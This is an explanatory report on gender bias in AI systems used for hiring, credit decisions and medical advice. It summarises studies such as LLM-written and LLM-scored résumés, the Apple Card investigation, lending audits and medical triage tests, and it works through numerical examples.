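Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers had six AI models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, 60 for each model and occupation. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers changed the job seeker's gender in the prompt and kept everything else the same. They then had models score the candidates and suggest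 a salary. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the plan that Elass et al. (2024) registered before the experiment, the job seeker was a woman in some prompts, a man in others, and of unstated gender in the rest.

In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

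This pattern hurts people trying to enter an occupation dominated by the other gender, such as women applying to be electricians or men applying to be nurses. Most applicants in either field would gain slightly. If such a tool were widely used, it could therefore help keep occupations segregated while selecting similar numbers of men and women overall.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains part of the conflict, since studies of different occupations will get different averages. But it cannot explain why Rozado's models favoured women across 70 professions, or why Ministral almost always chose the man. Those averages are far from zero, so the gaps in different occupations did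 not cancel out. The results also depend on the task and the choice of model.

Carrasco Farré's advice on auditing is more convincing. He wants auditors to examine each occupation separately, because a system could pass a test of its average results while treating men and women unequally in every occupation. Earlier audits of pymetrics, a commercial hiring platform, missed racial disparities because they pooled results across jobs, according to *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026).

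### What a small difference in scores can do

Employers often use scores to decide whom to consider at all, so even a 2.7% score gap can affect who is considered. The researchers simulated this first screen and found that, in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

A made-up example shows how a cut-off turns one gap into the other. Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's 73, which is 2.7% lower, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The pass rates then depend on where the employer sets the cut-off:

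| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 85 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 0.67 |

As the screen becomes stricter, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the impact ratio gets worse. The 4.8-point gap in the study is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of applicants pass. If half the men pass, women's impact ratio is 0.90, which is above the old four-fifths threshold, but if only a fifth of the men pass, it is 0.76, which is below it.

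The effect of a two-point difference also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If a model scores nearly every applicant between 70 and 80, two points will move a candidate past many rivals, but they would rarely change the outcome if scores ranged from 20 to 100.

Carrasco Farré calls the differences small but worries that a model can apply them automatically to thousands or even millions of applications. If 100,000 women applying for jobs in these occupations went through such a screen, a gap of 4.8 percentage points would mean that 4,800 fewer of them passed than would have at the men's rate.

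### From writing to screening

The models' résumés for men and women differed before anyone scored them. Antipov reports that the models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. Helping colleagues and taking on extra duties rarely leads to promotion.

To measure how much the wording revealed about gender, the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct gender references. They then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining text whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An employer who deletes names from AI-written résumés would therefore leave much of the gender signal in place. The 81% applies to résumés that models wrote for invented people, and a program might do better or worse with résumés that people write about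 themselves.

The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the stated gender. To see how this works, imagine one résumé that a model wrote for a man and another that it wrote for a woman. The total gap is the first résumé's score with the label "man" minus the second résumé's score with the label "woman". It splits into two parts:

total gap = (man's résumé labelled "man" − woman's résumé labelled "man") + (woman's résumé labelled "man" − woman's résumé labelled "woman")

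The first bracket measures the effect of the wording, because only the text changes. The second is a paired test in which only the label changes. If the three scores were 75, 74 and 72.5, wording would account for 1 point of the 2.5-point gap and the label for 1.5. Hiding the candidate's gender from the screening model would remove only the part due to the label.

In the experiment, models could score an identical document differently when the researchers changed the stated gender from female to male, and the document's wording also affected its score. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged twice, first when a model described her experience and again when a model scored it. A test of the screening model alone, using identical résumés, would detect only the second disadvantage.

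*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted words in AI-written German résumés that researchers associate with masculine traits, such as ambition and assertiveness, and with feminine traits, such as warmth and cooperation. It found no broad difference between résumés for men and women, which were also similar in length. This gives some reason for caution about the *PNAS* result on the writing stage, but does not directly contradict it, because a program trained to tell the résumés apart can use any combination of words, including ones that are not on a list of stereotypes. The difference in language between the two studies may also matter.

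When the models had detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, they relied less on stereotypes and the differences in wording were less pronounced. A woman who gives a chatbot her full work history is therefore probably at less risk of stereotyping than one who supplies only a job title and asks it to write the rest. The earlier experiment in which ChatGPT invented shorter careers for women is consistent with this. But detailed information did not remove the bias in how the models scored the finished résumés.

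### Suggested pay

The models also recommended lower pay for women. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, women's suggested pay was on average 1.6% below that of comparable men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real gender pay gap is especially large, the difference could reach about $186 a month. Unlike the gap in scores, the pay gap did not average out to zero, so a model could score men and women equally overall and still suggest lower pay for women.

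Carrasco Farré notes that 1.6% is far below the actual gender pay gap. Still, such a suggestion can affect a negotiation before the employer decides anything. A candidate who asks a chatbot what salary to request may treat the answer as an objective valuation of her work, without knowing that it would have suggested a higher figure to a man.

The result depended on the model and on how the researchers signalled gender. When they used men's and women's names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women. An employer can't assume that a finding about one model applies to another, even one released around the same time.

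### Telling the model to be fair

When the researchers told the models to ignore gender, it made almost no difference. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré, which is over seven times the 2.7% penalty in the most male-dominated occupations. The increase occurred regardless of occupation, so it would have widened women's lead in fields where they already had one.

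Neither instruction addresses the problem the study found, because a correction would have to help women in some occupations and men in others, by just a few per cent each time. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on instructions like these to correct bias. An employer that did so without checking the results could believe it had solved the problem when nothing had changed, or create a much larger gap in the other direction.

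### From tests to actual hires

None of these experiments followed real applicants to a job offer. The 4.8-point gap in the *PNAS* study comes from a simulated screen that used invented candidates, English text and US occupations, and the study did not measure lost jobs or wages. In a real company, a recruiter might read rejected candidates' résumés, or an interviewer might weigh other evidence, so the final gap could be smaller or larger than the model's.

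It is also unclear how closely the tested systems resemble the ones employers use. "We don't conclusively know which companies might be using these models," Rochana Chaturvedi told The Register, adding that companies usually don't disclose it. A commercial product may combine a language model with its own instructions, filters and scoring rules. The experiments show that the same model can give very different results when it is asked to choose between candidates instead of scoring them, or when the order of the candidates changes.

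The size of the combined effect depends on how many people use AI to write their résumés and then have them screened by AI. A woman who writes her own résumé avoids the wording a model would have chosen for her, but she can still face a biased screen. If she uses AI to write it and a person screens it, the outcome depends on how that person reacts to the wording. The experiment measured only how models react.

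Most of these tests also don't compare the software with the recruiters it would replace, and some evidence suggests that automation can help. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites work by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening reduced the gender gap in shortlisting by up to 43 percentage points. It also describes an experiment by Avery and colleagues in which human evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see the candidates' names. The gap disappeared when the names were hidden, and also when evaluators saw the names alongside a score from an AI system. A slightly biased model could therefore still make hiring fairer if the people it advises are more biased.

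### Does AI assessment deter women from applying?

A hiring tool can affect who gets a job by changing who applies, because some people may not want a machine to assess them. Irlenbusch and colleagues tested this in an online experiment. Participants wrote a job application, then chose between submitting it to compete with a fixed group of other candidates for a high payment and taking a safe alternative. Each participant made this choice under four arrangements: a human evaluator alone, a human advised by ChatGPT, ChatGPT advised by a human, and ChatGPT alone.

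Assessment by ChatGPT alone reduced the application rate by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men, compared with human evaluation. The 1.4-point difference would change the gender mix of applicants only slightly. If equal numbers of men and women were considering a job, and half of each group would apply under human evaluation, women's share of applicants would fall from 50% to about 49.2% under ChatGPT.

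AI involvement affected some candidates more than the average suggests. Before writing their applications, participants took a standard economic test of their willingness to compete for pay. Those who withdrew when AI was involved were people who disliked competition, while competitive people, especially men, kept applying. ChatGPT gave its highest ratings to applications from women who disliked competition, but these women underestimated their chances and applied least often. Competitive men made the opposite mistake, as those who applied had lower chances of success than those who stayed out, particularly with human evaluators.

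The reluctance remained in both arrangements that combined a human with the AI system. Telling participants whether the evaluator would know their gender made no difference to their decisions. The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight. A person who can overrule the system may protect applicants from its errors, but the system's presence will still put some of them off.

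Field evidence suggests the opposite. Avery and colleagues found that telling job seekers in the technology sector that AI would assess them could more than double the proportion of women among the top applicants. The women tended to believe that AI would be less prejudiced than a person. Irlenbusch and colleagues caution that the job seekers may also have been responding to what the use of AI suggested about the employer. Their experiment avoids that problem, but its participants were competing for a payment rather than a career.

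Women's beliefs about a particular tool may explain much of the disagreement. Ip found that knowing an algorithm might be biased deterred qualified women from applying, but that withholding gender from the algorithm reversed this effect. Women who expect prejudice from recruiters in their field may see software as an improvement, but it could deter them from applying if they expect it to mark them down. An employer would not see this in its impact ratio, which counts only the people who applied.

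## Do automated credit decisions disadvantage women?

A lender can disadvantage women even if its model never receives an applicant's gender. Two studies of online lending found that such models can underrate women as borrowers. The best-known complaint about automated credit was instead that husbands and wives who shared their money received very different credit limits.

### The Apple Card complaints

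Apple launched Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who could have one and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

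For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services, the state regulator, examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression analysis, which compares outcomes while holding other recorded factors constant. It also interviewed people who had complained and asked the bank to explain its decisions about them.

The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the bank could explain every disputed decision by lawful factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. But the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

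A couple can share all their money and still have separate credit histories. Among the couples who complained, some had only one spouse's name on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a credit line, while the other had a single card. Lenders treat experience with different kinds of debt as a sign of reliability, so a person with one card may get a lower limit even if she has always paid it off in full. Many couples avoid the problem by making one spouse an authorised user of the other's card, which requires no separate credit check. Apple Card did not allow this, so each spouse had to qualify alone.

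These findings leave open whether the same credit record implies the same chance of repayment for a woman as for a man. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regression that controls for everything a gender-blind model uses will find no effect of gender, even if the model systematically misjudges women. To detect such an error, an auditor has to look at who repaid.

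### How ignoring gender can hurt women

Suppose 700 men and 300 women with identical credit records apply for a one-year loan. If they all received it, 70 of the men (10%) and 18 of the women (6%) would default. A model that does not know their gender can learn only the rate for the whole group, which is 8.8% (88 out of 1,000).

If the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 8%, it will refuse all 1,000 people. It will turn away 282 women who would have repaid, even though the women's actual default rate meets its standard.

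If the lender accepts everyone, women pay too much instead. Assume that a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and that the lender only wants to break even. It then needs an interest rate that satisfies this equation:

(1 − default rate) × (1 + interest rate) = 1

| | Default rate | Break-even interest rate | Lender's return if everyone is charged 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.0% | 6.4% | +3.1% |
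| Men | 10.0% | 11.1% | −1.3% |
| Everyone | 8.8% | 9.6% | 0% |

The lender's profit on the women covers its losses on the men. With equal numbers of men and women, the combined default rate would be 8%, closer to the women's rate. Women therefore lose most where they are a small minority of borrowers.

Giving the model each applicant's gender would correct the women's price, but it would be disparate treatment, and the 630 of the 700 men who would have repaid would pay more because other men default. Ignoring gender also disadvantages women only if they repay better than men with the same record, and it would help them if they repaid worse.

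Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated how different laws would affect gender discrimination in lending. They trained machine-learning and traditional statistical models on public data from more than 300,000 borrowers at a global fintech lender. Some simulations followed US practice by excluding gender, and others allowed lenders to collect or use it. Excluding gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit.

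In one simulation, using gender in credit decisions cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, a summary from the university where two of the researchers worked. This resembles the example with the 8% limit, in which the lender could accept the women without refusing more men.

In the traditional models, discrimination arose because gender was missing from the calculation, as in the example above. In the machine-learning models, removing gender also changed which other features the training procedure created and kept. Some features predict repayment well only in combination with gender. A short work history, for instance, might be a warning sign for men but often reflect childcare for women. Without gender, the procedure might drop this feature or treat it the same way for everyone. Even so, the machine-learning models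 discriminated less than the traditional ones and predicted repayment better.

Kelley and colleagues also reduced discrimination by rebalancing the numbers of men and women in the training data. Estimating each applicant's likely gender reduced it further and slightly increased profit. These were simulations with one lender's data, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

### Income, career breaks and thin files

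A model that isn't given people's gender may partly replace it with proxies, according to INSEAD's *Removing Demographic Data Can Make AI Discrimination Worse* (2023). In lending, income can be one such proxy. Lenders have a good reason to consider income, since people who earn less have less money for repayments, but using it carries the effects of unequal pay into credit decisions.

Recorded income can also understate what a borrower can afford. US lenders may count only the applicant's own resources or also include money she can reasonably expect to use, such as a spouse's salary. The Apple Card application asked for both. A woman who works part-time may look less able to repay than she is if a lender counts only her own earnings.

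A career break can leave a woman with a lower income and a shorter work history long after she returns to work. If most people with employment gaps in the training data had lost their jobs, a model might treat her parental leave as a sign of financial trouble too.

A thin credit file, one with few accounts or little recent activity, gives the model little evidence of whether the applicant will repay. A woman may have helped pay a mortgage for 20 years, but if it was in her husband's name, her own file may not show those payments. Goldman Sachs tried to help some Apple Card applicants with little or no credit history by offering to consider their past purchases of Apple devices. Successful applicants received limits of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate.

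Selective labels can hide these mistakes. If the lender refuses the 300 women in the example, it will never learn that 282 of them would have repaid, and retraining the model on its records will not correct the error.

### What one lender's repayment data showed

Coots and colleagues obtained data that lenders rarely share, covering 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. The data included borrowers' repayments and the information the platform used to assess them. Software made all the decisions on approval and price. Because US lenders generally may not collect applicants' gender for such loans, the platform estimated it from first names.

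The researchers used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to women and men should be about equally profitable. Higher profits on loans to women suggest that the lender charges women too much for the risk they pose, as in the example where everyone pays 9.6%. The platform earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

Other explanations did not account for the gap. Men were the riskier borrowers and the platform had set higher profit targets for them, so a cautious lender's wish for higher returns on riskier loans did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer, which removed any advantage men might have had in finding cheap offers. Among people paying the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men.

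The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a similar model from the same information. When the model excluded race and gender, it predicted men's risk of default accurately but slightly overestimated women's. Adding both removed the error. In a simulation, adding them raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and reduced men's by 0.5. Men's average interest rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, while women's hardly changed.

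A developer could easily miss this error. The researchers measured overall accuracy as the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. That chance was 66.5% when the model excluded race and gender and 66.7% when it included them, so a lender that checked only this number would see almost no reason to investigate.

The results for race were the opposite. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default, and the platform earned only 7.7% on their loans, which suggests that these borrowers received relatively favourable prices. Adding race and gender to the model reduced Black applicants' approval rate by three percentage points. Evidence of racial bias in lending is therefore not evidence about gender bias.

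Some widely used figures combine race and gender. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites a finding that Black women were 256% more likely than white men to receive subprime loans, which carry worse terms. Because the two groups differ in both race and gender, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to gender. In the platform's data, loans to women were more profitable than loans to men within each racial group.

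The audit examined only one platform, and its test of profits on completed loans would not detect a lender that unfairly refused women but charged fair prices to those it accepted. But Coots and colleagues cite another study in which credit scores overestimated women's risk in the subprime market, so the problem may not be unique to this platform.

### Compared with loan officers

The audit cannot show whether women would have done better with human loan officers. Before the 1970s, American credit managers relied heavily on intuition, and women typically needed a male co-signer, even if they worked full-time. *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance* (Morse and Pence, 2020) concludes that replacing human discretion with algorithms reduces discrimination based on personal prejudice, although an algorithm's developers can introduce their own bias. This conclusion is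 not specific to gender, but a model that slightly overestimates women's risk could still be fairer than a loan officer who distrusts women.

The audit also does not show how a language model would treat borrowers. A language model might favor women, as many have in hiring tests, or repeat the errors in the credit records it receives. Madigan and colleagues tested groups of agents on credit data, but their experiments do not establish how a system in use at a lender would behave.

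### The law in the United States and the European Union

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits US lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars lenders from using sex as a variable in a credit score. For almost 50 years the regulation also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, removed that test in April 2026. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral feature breaks the rules only if it works as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with intent to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

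The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the laws on employment and housing, contains no language about the effects of a practice. It also says that fear of disparate-impact claims could push lenders to take gender into account. Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed looking at effects, and that protection against disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows disparate-impact claims.

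Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed one in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the other in October, according to Rouzer.

If the rule survives, women may have little protection under the act from the kind of error Coots and colleagues found. Before the change, the researchers thought overcharging women through inaccurate risk estimates could be unlawful disparate impact. But correcting the estimates by adding gender would have been unlawful disparate treatment. The new rule allows the accidental overcharge and still prohibits the correction. Estimating applicants' gender to help women, as Kelley and colleagues did, would apparently count as using a proxy with intent to favour them.

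The rule also prevents for-profit lenders from using sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise be refused. In May, the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans (*12 CFR Part 1002*). This will make it harder for outsiders to check whether businesses owned by women pay more for credit.

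People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, as the Supreme Court ruled in 2015. Federal enforcement has weakened, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). But 14 state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rules, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in court, according to *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026).

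The EU's ban on direct and indirect sex discrimination covers services such as credit, and the AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. According to Smith School of Business, the EU lets lenders collect gender data but not use an individual's gender to train a model. A European lender could therefore check whether women repay more often than men with the same score, without guessing anyone's gender from a name. However, it could not correct any error by adding gender to the model.

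## Do medical AI systems serve women less well?

Some medical AI systems miss disease more often in women than in men, while others work equally well for both or better for women. A system might also serve women badly by recommending less care for a woman than for a man with the same symptoms, or by describing her needs in milder terms to the person who decides what care she gets. Different studies examine each of these problems, and the strength of the evidence varies.

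### Chest X-rays and unbalanced training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained image-recognition models to detect 14 chest diseases, such as pneumonia. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% and kept the number of cases of each disease the same, so that only the mix of men and women changed.

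Models trained on only one sex performed worse on the other. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than when the sexes were equally represented. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone, so including women did not reduce accuracy for men.

The experiment shows what a badly unbalanced dataset would do, but it does not show that X-ray systems in hospitals fail women. Women accounted for 43.5% of the 112,120 images in the main dataset the researchers used. They measured performance by AUC, which is how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A hospital could not tell from the AUC how many sick women the model would miss, because that depends on the threshold the hospital sets for flagging a patient as sick.

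### Missed liver disease

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four types of model that earlier researchers had used to predict liver disease from blood tests. The data covered 441 men and 142 women in India. The models missed 44% of cases among women and 23% among men, according to Medical Xpress' *Gender bias revealed in AI tools screening for liver disease* (2022). None of the 30 earlier studies Straw and Wu reviewed had discussed sex differences.

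These percentages are false negative rates. A patient whose disease the model misses may go without further tests while her liver becomes more scarred. The selective labels problem arises here too, because the hospital might never learn of the mistake if her record shows no liver disease.

The gap did not show in overall accuracy. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was about three percentage points more accurate for women than for men, even though its false negative rate was 24 points higher for women. Fewer false alarms among healthy women partly offset the missed cases.

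Straw and Wu then trained the models on equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the false negative rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points:

| Model | More men than women | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +21.0 | +12.9 |
| Logistic regression | +24.1 | +29.2 |
| Support vector machine | +2.6 | −4.6 |
| Gaussian naïve Bayes | +19.3 | +19.8 |

Balancing the data helped one model, made little difference to another, widened the gap in a third and reversed it in the fourth. The researchers had no data from additional women, so they generated artificial records from the existing women's records, which could add little information about how the disease appears in women. In the balanced data, only 31% of the women's records showed liver disease, compared with 54% of the men's. This may have made some models more likely to class women as healthy.

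The choice of model mattered more than the balance of the data. On the unbalanced data, the support vector machine had the smallest gap and the highest overall accuracy (79%), so a developer could have narrowed the gap without losing accuracy.

### When a difference by sex is medically right

Part of the problem may lie in the blood tests. Straw and Wu cite research in which albumin, a protein the liver makes, predicted death better in men than in women. They also cite findings that normal levels of some markers differ by sex and that liver injury can cause milder changes in women's results.

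A single threshold for both sexes can fail women. Suppose a marker averages 20 in healthy women and 35 in women with the disease, but 30 in healthy men and 45 in men with it. In each group, the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.

| Threshold for further tests | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 37.5 | 69% | Almost none |
| Men, 37.5 | 7% | 7% |
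| Women, 27.5 | 7% | 7% |

The test misses most sick women when it uses the same threshold for everyone. Lowering the threshold for women makes it work equally well for both sexes. US lending law would forbid the equivalent correction to a credit score, but in medicine, using a patient's sex is good practice when it carries information about the body.

A difference by sex is therefore justified when it reflects a real difference in the body or in disease risk, and when it improves the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The lower threshold meets both conditions. A system that recommended weaker pain relief for women because its training text described women as exaggerating pain would meet neither.

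Taking sex into account can also help a model find women whom doctors might overlook. Researchers at Imperial College London used AI to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Women whose ECGs looked less like a typical woman's had a higher risk of heart failure and heart attacks than other women, according to the university's *AI model reads ECGs to identify female patients at higher risk*. Doctors and the public tend to think women's risk of heart disease is low, although women in the UK are twice as likely to die of coronary heart disease as of breast cancer.

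### What later diagnostic models achieved

Training separate models for men and women does not always improve predictions for women. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, a study of fatty liver disease, separate training improved predictions for men, but predictions for women remained poor. The researchers suspect that the data lacked risk factors specific to women, such as reproductive history and hormonal changes. If so, collecting the same few measurements from more women would not solve the problem.

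*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that training on both sexes gave the best results for predicting liver cancer. A model trained only on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women, which means it ranked a patient who would develop cancer below one who would not in about 7% of comparisons among men and 17% among women. A model trained only on women also did worse on men.

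*Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found that heart disease models missed disease more often in women and raised more false alarms in men, the same pattern as the single threshold in the example. But *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* found that models that look for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans performed better for women. A hospital therefore needs error rates by sex for the specific model it plans to use and the disease it plans to detect.

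### Advice that changes with gender and writing style

Language models raise a different problem, because they can respond to how a patient writes as well as to the symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 200 patient messages, some written for cancer clinics and others posted on a Reddit medical forum. They left out sex-specific cases, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

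The researchers edited each message in nine ways, such as swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language more uncertain or more dramatic, or adding typos and extra spaces. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered each message. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so they counted only changes beyond those that occurred when they resubmitted the unedited message.

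Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice on managing at home in 7.8% more cases than asking again did. Dramatic language changed it in 12.9% more. Some of these changes were dangerous because models wrongly switched to telling patients to manage at home. Both edits raised the rate of this error by more than five percentage points compared with asking again.

After most of the edits, models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men. Adding extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. This comparison is weaker evidence than a paired test because the women and men had written about different complaints, so the women's messages might have been harder to judge regardless of the gender shown to the model.

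Some of the edits may also have introduced errors. In one example that Gourabathina and colleagues print, a record that should contain no gender lists the patient, originally a woman, as male. In another, which should differ from the original only in its spacing, the word "male" appears in the middle of her sentences. If many test messages had such errors, some of the apparent effect of spacing would come from contradictory information about gender.

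MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that models were more likely to tell women to manage at home even after the researchers removed all gender cues. The paper itself also grouped patients by the gender each model guessed and found gaps between those groups too. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, so those gaps are better evidence of the kinds of cases that models associate with women than of how the models treat actual women.

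### A comparison with doctors

A change in advice after a gender swap can be medically right, since sex affects the likelihood of many diseases. To deal with this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with ten doctors. Three doctors judged each version of a case, and no doctor saw two versions of the same one. The researchers could then look only at cases in which the doctors' majority advice stayed the same after the swap. The table shows how often the doctors and models gave the correct advice on whether such a patient needed to see a clinician:

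| | Original gender | Swapped gender |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.5% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 83.9% | 60.8% |

Qwen and DeepSeek became much less accurate, while the other three models changed by three points or less. But a model can be unstable without being biased against women, and most differences in accuracy between patients who were originally female and those who were originally male were not statistically significant.

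The clearest exception was MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Its advice on seeing a clinician was 8.5 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. When the genders stated in the records were swapped, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate for the patients who were originally women. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it.

We can use the two figures to separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the label, if we assume that the two simply add up:

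- Original records: case effect + label effect = −8.5
- Swapped records: case effect − label effect = −5.5

Adding the equations gives a case effect of −7.0 points, which leaves −1.5 points for the label. The margin of error on each original figure is about five points, so the label may have had no effect. MedGemma gave women worse advice in this test mainly because of something in their cases other than the stated gender, so deleting gender from the records would probably have helped them little.

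The two studies also differ in the direction of the errors. The edits in the first study tended to reduce care, while the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. The studies used mostly different models and different tasks. In the first, models wrote full answers that another model then classified, while in the second they answered yes or no to each question.

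Doctors' majority advice is a reasonable standard, but it would not expose a bias most doctors share. The follow-up also excluded any case that mentioned terms such as pregnancy, menopause, endometriosis or breast cancer. This kept the gender swaps plausible, but a model could do well on the remaining cases and still serve women badly when they have conditions that mainly affect women. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

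### Other patient characteristics

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds, kept the medical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the results. The models also directed Black and homeless patients to urgent care or invasive procedures more often, and recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported these differences.

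More care is not always better, since unnecessary procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can distract from a physical illness. The results are relevant to gender bias, since LGBTQIA+ patients include transgender people, but they do not show that women in general received worse advice than men.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese language models and found that one, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication than men. A developer would need evidence that women with the same condition do well on less to justify this difference.

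A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies that tested language models for gender bias detected it. That count is weak evidence of how much harm patients face. Some of the studies examined tasks far from treatment, such as writing recommendation letters, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no bias.

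### How models describe the same needs

Social workers in England write long notes about older people who need care, and some councils now use language models to summarise them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether the summaries depend on the person's gender. He took records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and words, apart from gendered words such as "man" and "woman".

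Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a comparison.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in tone, topics or individual words. Gemma showed the most. Its summaries of men's records contained about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health. The totals for some individual words differed much more:

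| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

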